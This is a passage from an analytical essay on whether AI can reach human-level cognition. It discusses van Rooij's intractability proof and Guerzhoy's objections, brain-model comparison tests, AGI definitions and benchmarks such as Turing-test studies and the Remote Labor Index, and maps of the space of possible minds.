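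The proof in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect any number of error-free examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation *s* with a behaviour *b* that a person might show in it. Ingenia can use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented. The proof also assumes that human thought is a kind of computation, so a program that behaves like a human must exist.

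To make the problem exact, van Rooij and colleagues write each situation as a string of *n* binary digits and each behaviour as a string of fixed length. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of those that a person might show in situation *s*. Someone who picked behaviours at random would choose a human one with probability |*B*ₛ|/|*B*|. If behaviours had ten digits, for example, there would be 1,024 of them, and if four were human in a given situation, a random pick would succeed about 0.4 per cent of the time. Ingenia's task is to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, for which

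Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

The left side is the probability that the program does something human in a situation drawn from the data. This probability has to exceed chance by only a margin *ε*(*n*), which may be tiny as long as it does not shrink faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. Ingenia's method only has to find such a program with a probability *δ*(*n*), which may be equally small.

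Van Rooij and colleagues then connect this task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A box emits pairs, each made of a string *x* of *n* digits and a single digit *y*, and the problem is to tell which of two kinds of box it is. In a perfect box, some efficient program of at most *k* digits can work out *y* from *x* every time. In a chance box, no program of that length beats a coin toss by more than 1/2^(*n*^*c*), for some constant *c* between 0 and 1. If *c* is ½ and strings have 10,000 digits, that margin is about one in 10³⁰. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling the two kinds apart is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as a large family of problems that almost certainly have no fast solution.

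Suppose that Ingenia had a fast method. Somebody with a box could feed its pairs to the method, treating each *x* as a situation and each *y* as a behaviour, and setting *K* equal to *k*. They could test the program it returned on fresh pairs from the box, repeat this many times, and keep the best score. If the box were perfect, at least one attempt would almost certainly find a program clearly better than a coin toss. If it were a chance box, no such program would exist. The best score would therefore quickly identify the box. Since there is no quick way to identify the box, there is no fast method for Ingenia.

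Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI system companies can produce in the next few decades is at best a "decoy", which looks human in casual use but fails under careful testing. They extend the result to single abilities such as language and reasoning, because if engineers could quickly build those one at a time and then quickly join them together, they would have a fast way to build the whole mind.

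### Guerzhoy's objections

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, accepts that Perfect-vs-Chance is hard but finds a mistake in the step that connects it to people. The pairs in the argument come from the box, and a box can contain anything a computer can generate efficiently. A method that learned well from human behaviour might learn nothing from such a box and so fail to tell the boxes apart. Its existence would then be consistent with Perfect-vs-Chance being hard.

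The proof is valid if Ingenia's method does have to work on every possible source of data, as the paper's appendix requires. But then it shows only that no fast method can learn everything, which theorists had known in outline since the 1980s. Human behaviour is one highly structured source among countless others. For instance, people playing chess mostly make legal moves.

Guerzhoy shows the flaw in the proof by replacing human behaviour with another task. The mathematics does not depend on the data coming from people, so the same proof would show that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones, or to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection. Machines learned to classify ImageNet photographs in 2012. Similarly, deciding whether a list of logical conditions can all hold at once is NP-hard in general, but computers do it quickly when each condition has only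 two parts, so showing that a particular list is hard requires examining that list.

To repair the proof, someone would have to show that human behaviour itself is hard to learn, which would require an exact mathematical definition of it that nobody has. A defender might argue that some human behaviour must be unlearnable because people can follow any set of instructions, including the steps of a code designed to be impossible to reverse. Guerzhoy replies that people do such things with pen and paper. If their notes are in the training data, the problem may become easy. If the notes are hidden, the problem is hard for an uninteresting reason, as it is when someone enciphers a message with a secret random key. No human onlooker could predict that message either, so a machine's failure to do so would hardly count against its being human-like.

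A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that make a learner favour some patterns over others. No learner is best at everything, but convolutional networks are particularly good with photographs because their structure suits how images are organised. Some learner may have biases that suit human behaviour in the same way, though Guerzhoy doesn't say that anyone has found such a learner. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved human-like AI to be inevitable, but he argues that nobody has proved it to be infeasible either.

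### What is left of the case against training

The theorem's low bar makes its conclusion hard to accept for another reason. Chatbots do far better than chance in ordinary conversation, because their replies are usually things a person would say, while a random string of letters almost never is. Van Rooij and colleagues can answer that the theorem is about what happens as situations become more complex, and that chatbots will fail there. But the proof does not establish that chatbots will fail, so experiments would have to settle it.

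The pair have since restated their conclusion more strongly. In June 2026 van Rooij and Olivia Guest published *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, which warns psychologists against using AI systems in place of human participants. In the accompanying news release, Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij says that AI systems "can never be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition" and will not get close even with astronomical resources. The 2024 paper's claim was about the next few decades. The new claim rests on the same earlier research, so Guerzhoy's objection applies to it too. It is also hard to reconcile with the performance of language models on stated tasks, unless "human-level cognition" means something other than performance.

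Van Rooij and colleagues make one point separately from the theorem that does survive, which is that many procedures can produce the same behaviour. A computer can sort a list by repeatedly swapping neighbours or by inserting each item in its place, with the same result. So a machine that learns to reproduce what people do may do it in a different way, and its makers could not tell from the behaviour alone.

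Mineault and colleagues offer some evidence that this has happened. They looked at how success rates fall as tasks get longer, measuring length by the time people need. If a worker is equally likely to go wrong in every minute, the length at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time should be about 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds half the time (ln 0.8 divided by ln 0.5). OpenAI's GPT-3 had roughly that ratio. From GPT-4 to Anthropic's Mythos the ratio has stayed near 0.2, although the length at which models succeed half the time went from 4 minutes to 16 hours. For people it is 0.04, because their success declines much more gradually. People in the data succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks and about 20 per cent of the time on 16-hour ones. With a constant chance of going wrong, they would have completed fewer than one in a thousand of the 16-hour tasks.

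Models became far more capable, but their pattern of failure did not become more human. Mineault and colleagues suggest that people notice their mistakes and change course where models do not. That may be part of the reason. But if the figures pool people of different skill, the human curve would also look gradual because the strongest workers would account for most of the long tasks completed.

### Checking the likeness

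If behaviour does not reveal how a machine works, someone who wants to know whether it works like a person has to look inside both. The NeuroAI Turing Test is a procedure for doing this without a theory of either. Researchers show the same pictures, sounds or tasks to several animals or people and record their brain activity, and they record the activity inside the model under the same conditions. They choose a measure of how far apart two sets of recordings are, and correct it for noise. Then they calculate two sets of distances:

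*Δ*(organisms) = the distance between each pair of brains

*Δ*(model) = the distance between the model and each brain

The model passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two sets and the model's distances are not systematically larger. Suppose one monkey's brain activity predicts another's with a correlation of 0.6. A model that predicts each monkey's activity equally well passes, even though it leaves much of that activity unexplained, because another monkey would predict it no better.

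By this standard, some models are already close. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* reports that in the part of a macaque's brain that recognises objects, the best models reach about 90 per cent of the consistency between animals, and the figure for mouse visual cortex is nearly as high. Models also come close in a region that rats and mice use for navigation. They remain far below the standard in a frontal region of the primate brain, and clearly below it for human hearing. These results all concern single regions. A model of a whole organism would also have to match the organism's behaviour, and no model does. A model with superhuman abilities would fail on behaviour alone, since anyone could tell it from a person.

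The test is easier to pass when the data are poor, because a real difference can go unnoticed with few animals or noisy recordings. Finding no difference therefore does not establish likeness. The paper acknowledges this problem and recommends repeating the test with richer experiments and several measures.

Choosing a measure is a harder problem. Each measure gives a different test, and according to the paper, the right one depends on the researcher's scientific question. Choosing one means taking a view on which features of brain activity are important, just as someone trying to emulate a brain must decide which features are letters and which are stains. Some transistors in Jonas and Kording's chip merely happened to follow the screen's brightness, and two systems could share patterns like that yet compute quite different things. A researcher can therefore measure likeness without a theory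 of the brain, but needs at least a partial theory to know whether the likeness is important. Guest's comparison with the tides, in the Radboud release, applies to models that merely predict the brain's activity, since people had accurate tide tables long before they knew what caused tides.

### Training on brain data

If training on behaviour does not determine the inner process, developers could train on recordings of that process in the brain. Donoso, who works at a neurotechnology company, argues that writing and speech come from brain activity but carry only a small part of it, so brain recordings may hold information that text lacks. Recordings are scarce and expensive, so he would reserve them for the most valuable steps of training, including those that now depend on people's ratings of answers and on written examples of human reasoning.

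Mineault and colleagues have a similar aim. They use "cognitive dark matter" for abilities that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from it, such as monitoring one's own work, switching strategy, or arriving at a new explanation. They would add three kinds of training data: brain recordings made while people behave; records of people at work, such as their eye movements or a running commentary on their own thoughts; and the hidden quantities that psychologists' models infer from behaviour. The last kind depends on theory, because it helps only if those models are roughly right about how people think.

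Early results are encouraging but narrow. Adjusting audio and video models to fit brain activity has improved their performance on some tasks involving meaning and social understanding, and other experiments have made models harder to fool with doctored inputs. The data for the abilities that Mineault and colleagues care about most do not exist yet. They examined 21 intensive brain-imaging datasets and found them heavily skewed towards vision and language, which AI already does well. They propose starting with about 500 hours of recordings, and say that whether training on brain data will instil the missing abilities is an empirical question.

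Training on brain data would also weaken the NeuroAI Turing Test as evidence. The test is informative partly because models that learned only to recognise objects turned out to resemble brains without being trained to. A model trained to match brain recordings would be expected to match more recordings of the same kind, so developers would have to test it on new people, new tasks and preferably brain regions left out of the training.

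Making a human-like mind without a theory of the brain is therefore impossible only in a limited sense. Nobody can currently design a mind that works as a human mind does, starting from an account of its parts. Nor can anyone fully check whether a machine works that way, because neuroscientists do not know which similarities matter. A better theory would remove both obstacles. Nobody has shown that copying a brain or training a machine must fail, and judging whether a machine behaves like a person, or does a job as well as one, requires no theory of the brain.

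## Human level as a standard of performance

Machines have matched people on many tasks, starting with arithmetic, so human level is an attainable standard when it means performance. But many disputes about whether AI has reached it come from comparing the same system with different people.

### Which human

Suppose testers give an AI system and people the same three tasks: drafting a contract, diagnosing a rash from a photograph and a patient's notes, and finding the quickest way out of a building from its floor plan. The testers mark each task out of 100.

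| Who does the tasks | Contract | Rash | Floor plan | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average adult | 20 | 20 | 65 | 35 |
| Typical lawyer | 80 | 20 | 65 | 55 |
| Typical doctor | 20 | 80 | 65 | 55 |
| Typical architect | 20 | 20 | 95 | 45 |
| Those three specialists as a team | 80 | 80 | 95 | 85 |
| Best person alive at each task | 95 | 95 | 98 | 96 |
| AI system | 85 | 85 | 55 | 75 |

The system drafts contracts better than the typical lawyer and diagnoses rashes better than the typical doctor. Its mean score is more than twice the average adult's and at least 20 points above that of any single specialist, because specialists score poorly outside their own fields. By these comparisons it is past human level. But the three specialists beat it when they work as a team, and so does the best person alive at each task. It also falls short if human level means matching the average adult on every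 task, because it does worse than the average adult on the floor plan.

The right comparison depends on what someone wants to know. A law firm should compare the system with a lawyer, but a tenant who cannot afford a lawyer should compare it with what he would write himself. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd favours comparing AI with specialists, since employers do not fill most jobs with randomly selected people. He describes a scheme from researchers at Google DeepMind that compares AI with skilled people over a wide range of non-physical tasks. A system that beats half of them is "competent", one that beats 90 per cent is "expert", and one that beats everybody is superintelligent. In their 2025 update, the researchers placed AI one level below competent.

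Such distinctions would matter less if the whole human range were a very small part of the scale. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, describes and rejects an argument for that view. According to the argument, the brains of the slowest and cleverest people are almost identical, so the difference in their intelligence must be tiny compared with the range of possible intelligence. If so, an improving AI would go from below the least able person to above the most able almost immediately.

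Grace answers that clever people may have the same design as everyone else and be better copies of it. She imagines rocket cars that look alike but differ widely in top speed because some have faults, such as a broken fuel tank, and a hobbyist's car that goes two miles an hour. Repairing a rocket car might take an afternoon, while developing the hobbyist's car into one might take two centuries of engineering, even if both are equally slow today. Human variation may be similar if much of it comes from harmful mutations. Evolution would then maintain a spread of ability however hard it was to design a better brain, so the spread would not show how fast engineers will cross it. Grace adds that a dead person's brain also closely resembles a living one, yet AI surpassed the abilities of the dead long ago without quickly surpassing those of the living.

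Her objection removes one reason for assuming that the human range is narrow, but it does not show that the range is wide. How quickly AI crosses that range still has to be measured task by task.

### Passing for a person

In Turing's imitation game, the baseline is whichever person the interrogator talks to alongside the machine. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 126 psychology students and 158 paid online participants to play it. An interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which was the person. Interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 per cent of its games, Meta's LLaMa-3.1 in 56 per cent, and ELIZA, a simple rule-following chatbot from the 1960s, in 23 per cent.

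Jones and Bergen had instructed GPT-4.5 to play an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang and mostly replies in fewer than five words. When they told it only to convince the interrogator that it was human, the share of tests in which interrogators judged it to be the human fell to 36 per cent.

A perfect imitation would score 50 per cent, because interrogators could only guess. GPT-4.5 scored 73 per cent, so interrogators were detecting some difference between the machine and the person and taking that difference as a sign that the machine was the person. GPT-4.5 therefore matched their idea of how a person chats online better than the actual people did.

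That is a remarkable result about imitation, but it is weak evidence of human-level performance at anything else. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Those who judged a player human because it lacked some piece of knowledge tended to be right, and the instructions for the 19-year-old persona told the machine not to have, or pretend to have, wide knowledge of the world. A machine may therefore do better at this game by performing below its ability. Jones and Bergen call it a test of humanlikeness, not a direct test of intelligence. But they deny that stylistic tricks explain the whole result, because the machine had to seem more human than a real person in every game it won.

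The result also depends on the rules. Temtsin (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, ran a three-player game with no time limit, and only one participant mistook the language model for the human. This may be partly because participants took more than five minutes on average to decide, but the experiment also used an older model, GPT-4. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a far larger game in which over 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a chatbot. They identified their partner correctly in 68 per cent of all games, but in only 60 per cent of games with a chatbot.

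### The claim that AI is already generally intelligent

In a February 2026 commentary in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science, argued that current language models are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. They started from a common informal definition, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that general intelligence is the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do.

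According to Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, Chen and his co-authors say general intelligence requires breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within them. It does not require perfection, mastery of every domain, human-like workings or abilities beyond any person's. They sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest includes ordinary conversation, the expert tier includes gold medals at academic olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields, and the superhuman tier consists of revolutionary scientific discoveries. They hold that AI has reached the first two, which is more than we ask of other people before we call them intelligent.

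Chen and colleagues compare the system with a single person. In the invented table, that would be the lawyer, the doctor or the architect, all of whom also score poorly in some columns. Chen says of large language models (LLMs) that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". Someone who compares the system with the team of specialists, or who requires a good score in every column, can accept the same evidence and disagree.

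Several replies are about how the machine works, not how well it performs. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, cites the old example of a table that lists a suitable reply to every possible message. It would produce the right behaviour, but the only intelligence would be its programmers'. He argues that knowing a human brain produced an answer is therefore relevant evidence, just as a shopper should be less willing to trust the look of fruit after learning that many people are making convincing fakes. This is a good reason to separate behaving intelligently from being intelligent, but it does not count against the claim that a machine performs as well as a person.

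Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objects that we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation of their behaviour, whereas we can explain the behaviour of language models as statistical prediction of the next word or piece of a word. He would want evidence of behaviour that this mechanism cannot fully account for. But by that rule, a neuroscientist who explained all of a person's behaviour by the firing of neurons would have shown that the person was not intelligent. The explanation of language models is also less complete than Vannacci suggests. Developers train a model to predict the next word, but Bergen says we lack a detailed account of how its abilities emerged.

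Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, make a stronger case because part of it concerns performance. In an experiment they describe, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still answered confidently. Testers could score this difference from the answers alone. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors also point to models' lack of persistent goals and their dependence on people to set tasks and correct errors.

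They were less convincing about mathematics. They discounted AI's proofs as rapid searching and recombining of known techniques, sometimes on problems that had stayed open only because they were obscure. AI has since been involved in work on some of the most famous problems in mathematics. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It also mentions a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, in the proof-checking language Lean. Such results arguably belong in the superhuman tier, which Chen and his co-authors did not think general intelligence required.

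Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, sees an inconsistency in the commentary. It defines general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, and then dismisses the demand for a body as anthropocentric bias, although many human tasks involve moving about. He has a point, unless the word "cognitive" already excludes those tasks. The commentary drops the requirement that machines work as people do, but it still uses people to decide which tasks matter and how well a machine must do them. Will Conner asks why a system that never forms goals of its own should count as generally intelligent. Chen and co-authors compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked, but Conner finds the comparison too brief to settle the matter.

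*Turing cycles* (2026) argues that the question of whether AI has human-level intelligence is flawed, because the term covers a loose collection of related abilities. On this view, AI has human-level intelligence in one sense and lacks it in another. The invented table leads to roughly the same conclusion, which leaves the practical problem of choosing the abilities for its columns.

### Scoring AI against human abilities

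In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* recounts that the psychologist Gary Marcus, one of the critics of the *Nature* commentary, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus had helped to write a definition himself in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

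Hendrycks and colleagues base their list of abilities on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from over a century of factor analysis of people's test scores. The theory arranges abilities in a hierarchy, with the general factor *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities below those. Hendrycks and colleagues derive ten components from it, adapt human tests to measure them, and give each component 10 per cent of the total. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent, and GPT-5, a 2025 model that newer ones have since overtaken, scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but only 3 out of 10 for speed and zero for storing new long-term memories.

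The standard is higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100 per cent represents mastery of everything they test, not just a college degree, so many graduates would presumably fall short. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) nevertheless rates the definition highly for specifying precisely which human it means. Systems from 2025 clearly fail to meet the definition, because it requires parity across all the abilities. It is unclear, though, whether a machine that acts only when prompted could meet it, and Conner and the *Nature* commentary disagree on this.

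Adding up the ten scores lets strength in one ability hide a total lack of another. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90 per cent overall and nothing for long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ability profile alongside the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) changes the arithmetic instead. If *x*₁ to *x*₁₀ are the ten scores, each between 0 and 1, the total is

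AGI*ₚ* = ((*x*₁*ᵖ* + … + *x*₁₀*ᵖ*) / 10)^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary mean, and GPT-5 gets 57 per cent. Lower values of *p* penalise uneven scores. With *p* = ½ GPT-5 gets about 49 per cent, and as *p* approaches 0 its total falls to zero because one of its scores is zero. The data do not determine *p*. Choosing it requires a judgement about how far one ability can make up for another, so two people can reach very different totals from the same ten scores.

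A human-level standard also differs from a human-like one in letting one ability make up for another. Developers can partly compensate for a model's lack of lasting memory by giving it a very long text to read before each answer. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "contortion" that hides a weakness, and say it is expensive and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. If so, a test made of such tasks would expose the failure. But where the workaround succeeds, a standard based only on performance gives no reason to mark the machine down, just as nobody marks down a forgetful engineer who keeps good notes. Tests of the narrow abilities found in people partly measure how humanlike a machine is, though they may still help predict which tasks it will fail.

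It is uncertain how well a test score predicts a machine's other behaviour, because the evidence linking the two comes from research on people. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) cites a comparison in which researchers ranked language models by their scores on psychological questionnaires for humans and then by their behaviour on matching practical tasks. The rankings did not agree, and for sexism and racism they ran in opposite directions. Those are attitudes, not abilities, so the result does not directly undermine a memory test, but it is a reason to check each link again in machines.

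### Paid work and easy questions

Another way to choose the tasks is to use work that people already pay for. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its model Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

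Human level on this index is probably about 50 per cent rather than 100, or higher if judges allow many ties, because judges should rate a second freelancer of equal skill at least as good as the first roughly half the time. By that standard, 41.3 per cent is not far below a typical professional, although only one model scored that high and the next best scored half as much. The index is also an average, while a client cares about a particular project. A system that does four projects in ten as well as a professional may still be of little use if the client has to check all ten to find them.

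Kelly and colleagues instead looked for failures on questions that most people find easy. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best of 18 models got 96 to 98 per cent right. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, the same five averaged 85.8 per cent. They scored 100 per cent when one success in several tries was enough, so they can do these tasks but do not do them every time.

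Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate test of vision, found a similar weakness. Before GPT-6 Astra was added, all eight models had failed 461 of the 2,876 questions in all three attempts, which suggests a limitation that the models share rather than a quirk of one company's training.

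The exam does not measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had got it wrong at least once in four tries, and if failure on it would look absurd. The consistency rule is also stricter than it sounds. A person who gets each easy question right 99 per cent of the time will get four in a row right only 96 per cent of the time, so a fair judgement of whether models reach human level requires people to sit the exam under the same rule.

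The two tests compare AI with different humans: the freelancer who did the job and an ordinary person who can count mugs. AI has gained quickly on the freelancer but still makes mistakes that the ordinary person rarely would. Someone buying freelance work could reasonably ignore mistakes in counting mugs, but someone who wants a machine to read warning lights in a control room could not.

### Asking something other than whether AI matches people

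In "The next Turing tests", published in *Science* in August 2026, the AI researcher José Hernández-Orallo and six co-authors from several fields argue against organising evaluation around whether AI can imitate, match or replace people. They propose three standpoints, according to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary from the Cambridge research centre CHIA. Diversity concerns whether a system's strengths and weaknesses suit a particular role. Partnership concerns whether people who work with the system become more capable or come to rely on it and lose their own skills. Systemicity concerns whether using it benefits society in the long run.

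Diversity works well for the invented system. It would be suitable for drafting contracts and unsuitable for planning escape routes, and nobody would have to decide whether it had reached human level. Partnership can reverse a verdict based on performance alone. A tutoring program that solves every problem better than any teacher might leave pupils less able to solve problems themselves, and only a study of the pupils would reveal it. By the time such a study has followed a class for several years, the school will probably be using a different program.

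These proposals drop the requirement that AI match people, but they still use people as a reference. People would choose the roles, and the evidence of partnership would come largely from how people fare. Other measures would be needed to determine whether a system suited to a law office is more intelligent than one suited to a laboratory, or whether that comparison makes sense.

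## The space of possible minds

People who talk about a space of possible minds think that minds differ as cities do. One city may lie further north and another may have more people, but neither is "more" than the other overall. On this view, a system suited to a law office and one suited to a laboratory might differ in several ways, without one ranking higher on a single scale. According to Premise 3 of the argument against the human standard, the human mind is one point in a wide space of this kind. Premise 4 is the conclusion that we should assess AI as its own point.

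### Maps of minds

The phrase "the space of possible minds" goes back to a 1984 paper by the computer scientist Aaron Sloman. He wanted researchers to stop dividing things into those with minds and those without, and to study the many differences between systems (Ball, 2022). His examples included adults and infants, chimpanzees and mice, and identical computers running different programs. He thought the space had "not two but many extremes", and also gaps, so that small steps would not lead from every mind to every other.

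Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, lists fifteen divisions from Sloman's paper. Fourteen are choices between two options, such as whether a system works serially or in parallel, or whether it can put off a goal or must pursue it at once. If any option could go with any other, these fourteen would allow 2¹⁴, or 16,384, kinds of mind, but they don't measure how far apart two kinds are. Sloman later added a second space of niches, which are sets of requirements that a design might have to meet. He expected comparisons between designs to reveal trade-offs and seldom a simple yes or no. In 2010 he still thought that researchers lacked good concepts for describing and comparing designs (*An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*).

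Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, described a simpler map in a 2008 passage that Yampolskiy quotes. A tiny circle holds all humans, a larger but still tiny one holds all life on Earth, and the rest of the huge map holds minds in general. The map lies within an even larger space of optimisation processes, which includes natural selection because evolution produces complex designs without thinking. The map has regions but no axes, so it shows only which groups contain which others.

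Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, an entry on a website about AI and its goals, argues that the space of possible minds is very large. If making a mind involves a billion yes-or-no design choices, there are 2^1,000,000,000 possible designs, and a claim about every possible mind has that many chances to be false. But a large number of cases does not show that an exception exists. The claim that every positive whole number is a sum of four squares (counting zero as a square) has infinitely many chances to be false, yet mathematicians proved it in the eighteenth century. The entry allows that most designs may share some properties.

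Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, tried to describe the space of possible minds mathematically. He treats a mind as a program that behaves intelligently when run. Every program is a string of binary digits, which can be read as a whole number, so each mind has its own number. To prove that there are infinitely many minds, he takes a mind whose favourite number is *N*, makes a copy whose favourite number is *N* + 1, and repeats the step for ever. In principle, a computer could list all minds by going through the whole numbers and keeping those that encode one. Rice's theorem rules out a general procedure for recognising them, so Yampolskiy suggests putting a time limit on each check.

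This shows that the space is infinite, but not that it is wide. Infinitely many minds could differ only in their favourite number and be almost identical, just as a line one centimetre long has infinitely many points. A mind's number also doesn't show where it is in the space, because changing a single digit can turn a program that plays chess into one that crashes. Yampolskiy calls the differences among the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived trivial in the full spectrum of minds. He may be right, but his numbering doesn't measure difference, so it can't support the claim.

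Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, wrote about the space of possible minds in 2018 for the website Edge. He includes extraterrestrial minds and minds that evolution could have produced but never did. He mainly asks where in the space consciousness occurs, and he thinks answering this requires splitting consciousness into parts. A machine might be aware of its surroundings, for instance, but feel no emotion and be unable to suffer. In people these capacities usually occur together, so we rarely need separate scales for them.

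In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly argues against the idea of a single scale of intelligence. He asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel, and says that scientists have no evidence of any such ranking. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person can do, but its mind is weaker in other ways. Kelly places animals, calculators and search engines in a space whose dimensions are types of thinking, such as deduction, spatial reasoning and long-term memory. He puts the human mind in a corner of this space because it evolved to keep one species alive on one planet.

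Kelly also says that no mind can be best at everything, since engineers must always trade one quality against another. That is true on a fixed budget. For example, a pocket knife has worse scissors than a good pair at the same price. But a developer who can afford a larger network and more training may improve many abilities at once, so trade-offs alone do not show that a general system must be mediocre.

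Ball's *The Book of Minds* suggests that one dimension might be intelligence (how much information processing a mind does between stimulus and response) and another might be experience (how much inner life it has). Memory and purpose are other candidates. People form a cloud in this space, with chimpanzees perhaps in another cloud nearby and octopuses much further out. Babies may have less intelligence than adults but no less experience. The Guardian's *Animal Magic* (2022) uses the same two axes for AI, and describes computers as moving away from us in this space because they are gaining intelligence but no experience.

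Ball says that nobody knows the coordinates yet, and one reviewer of *The Book of Minds* complains that deciding where things fit seems to involve a lot of guesswork. It is also unclear what belongs in the space. Ball's working definition is that a thing has a mind if there is something it is like to be that thing, and he holds that every computer so far is mindless. Francescotti (2023), in *All manner of mind*, sees a tension between this and Ball's advice to admit many kinds of system. He adds that memory, imagination and intelligence might all occur without feeling. A space that excludes every existing machine is useless for judging AI, so its dimensions should be abilities.

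In a 2007 study by Gray, Gray and Wegner, people judged the mental capacities of 13 targets. According to *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, from a Macmillan psychology textbook, people's judgments varied along two dimensions: experience, such as the ability to feel pain, and agency, such as the ability to plan. Participants rated ordinary adults high on both, and rated a man in a persistent vegetative state as having some experience and very little agency. The two dimensions form a map of minds, but the map is based on what people believe about minds, so a chatbot's position on it would depend on the impression it gave.

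### Four minds on four scales

A mind can have a literal position in this space only if the space has named dimensions, a way to measure every system on each of them, and a definition of the distance between two positions. Yampolskiy quotes Ivan Havel's proposal to have one axis for every conceivable ability, human or not. Some axes would have numerical scales, while others would only run from weaker to stronger or record whether an ability was present.

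Suppose testers score an ordinary adult, a crow, a chess engine and a language model out of 100 on playing chess, making tools to reach food, answering written questions, and finding food hidden weeks before. The scores below are invented, but crows would do well on some of these tests. According to The Guardian, New Caledonian crows make hooks and store them for later, and scrub jays, which belong to the same family, find hundreds of their own food stores and visit the most perishable first.

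| | Chess | Tools | Written questions | Hidden food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 30 | 90 | 70 | 40 |
| Crow | 0 | 50 | 0 | 85 |
| Chess engine | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model | 50 | 0 | 90 | 0 |

One system clearly outranks another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. If *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on are the first system's scores and *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on are the second's, the condition is

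*a*ᵢ ≥ *b*ᵢ for every *i*, and *a*ᵢ > *b*ᵢ for some *i*

The person outranks the crow on the first three abilities. Adding hidden food as a fourth removes that ranking, so none of the four systems outranks any other. Mathematicians call this kind of relation a partial order because it ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. A new dimension can undo a ranking, but it cannot create one between two systems that each already had an advantage over the other. We should therefore expect few kinds of mind to outrank one another in a space with hundreds of dimensions, though a new language model might well outrank its predecessor.

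To rank all four systems, somebody has to choose weights. The overall score is then

*S* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + *w*₄*x*₄

where the *x*s are a system's four scores and the *w*s are weights that add up to 1. The next table gives the totals for equal weights, and for three schemes that put 0.7 on one ability and 0.1 on each of the others.

| Weights | Person | Crow | Chess engine | Language model |
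|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 57.5 | 33.8 | 25 | 35 |
| Mostly chess | 41 | 13.5 | 70 | 44 |
| Mostly written questions | 65 | 13.5 | 10 | 68 |
| Mostly hidden food | 47 | 64.5 | 10 | 14 |

Each system comes first once, and the scores give no reason to prefer one row over another. But if one system scores higher than another on every dimension, no positive weights can reverse their order. For example, the person beats the crow under any positive weights if only the first three abilities count. Formal measures such as Legg and Hutter's also require a choice of weights.

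Distance depends on even more choices. The usual formula is

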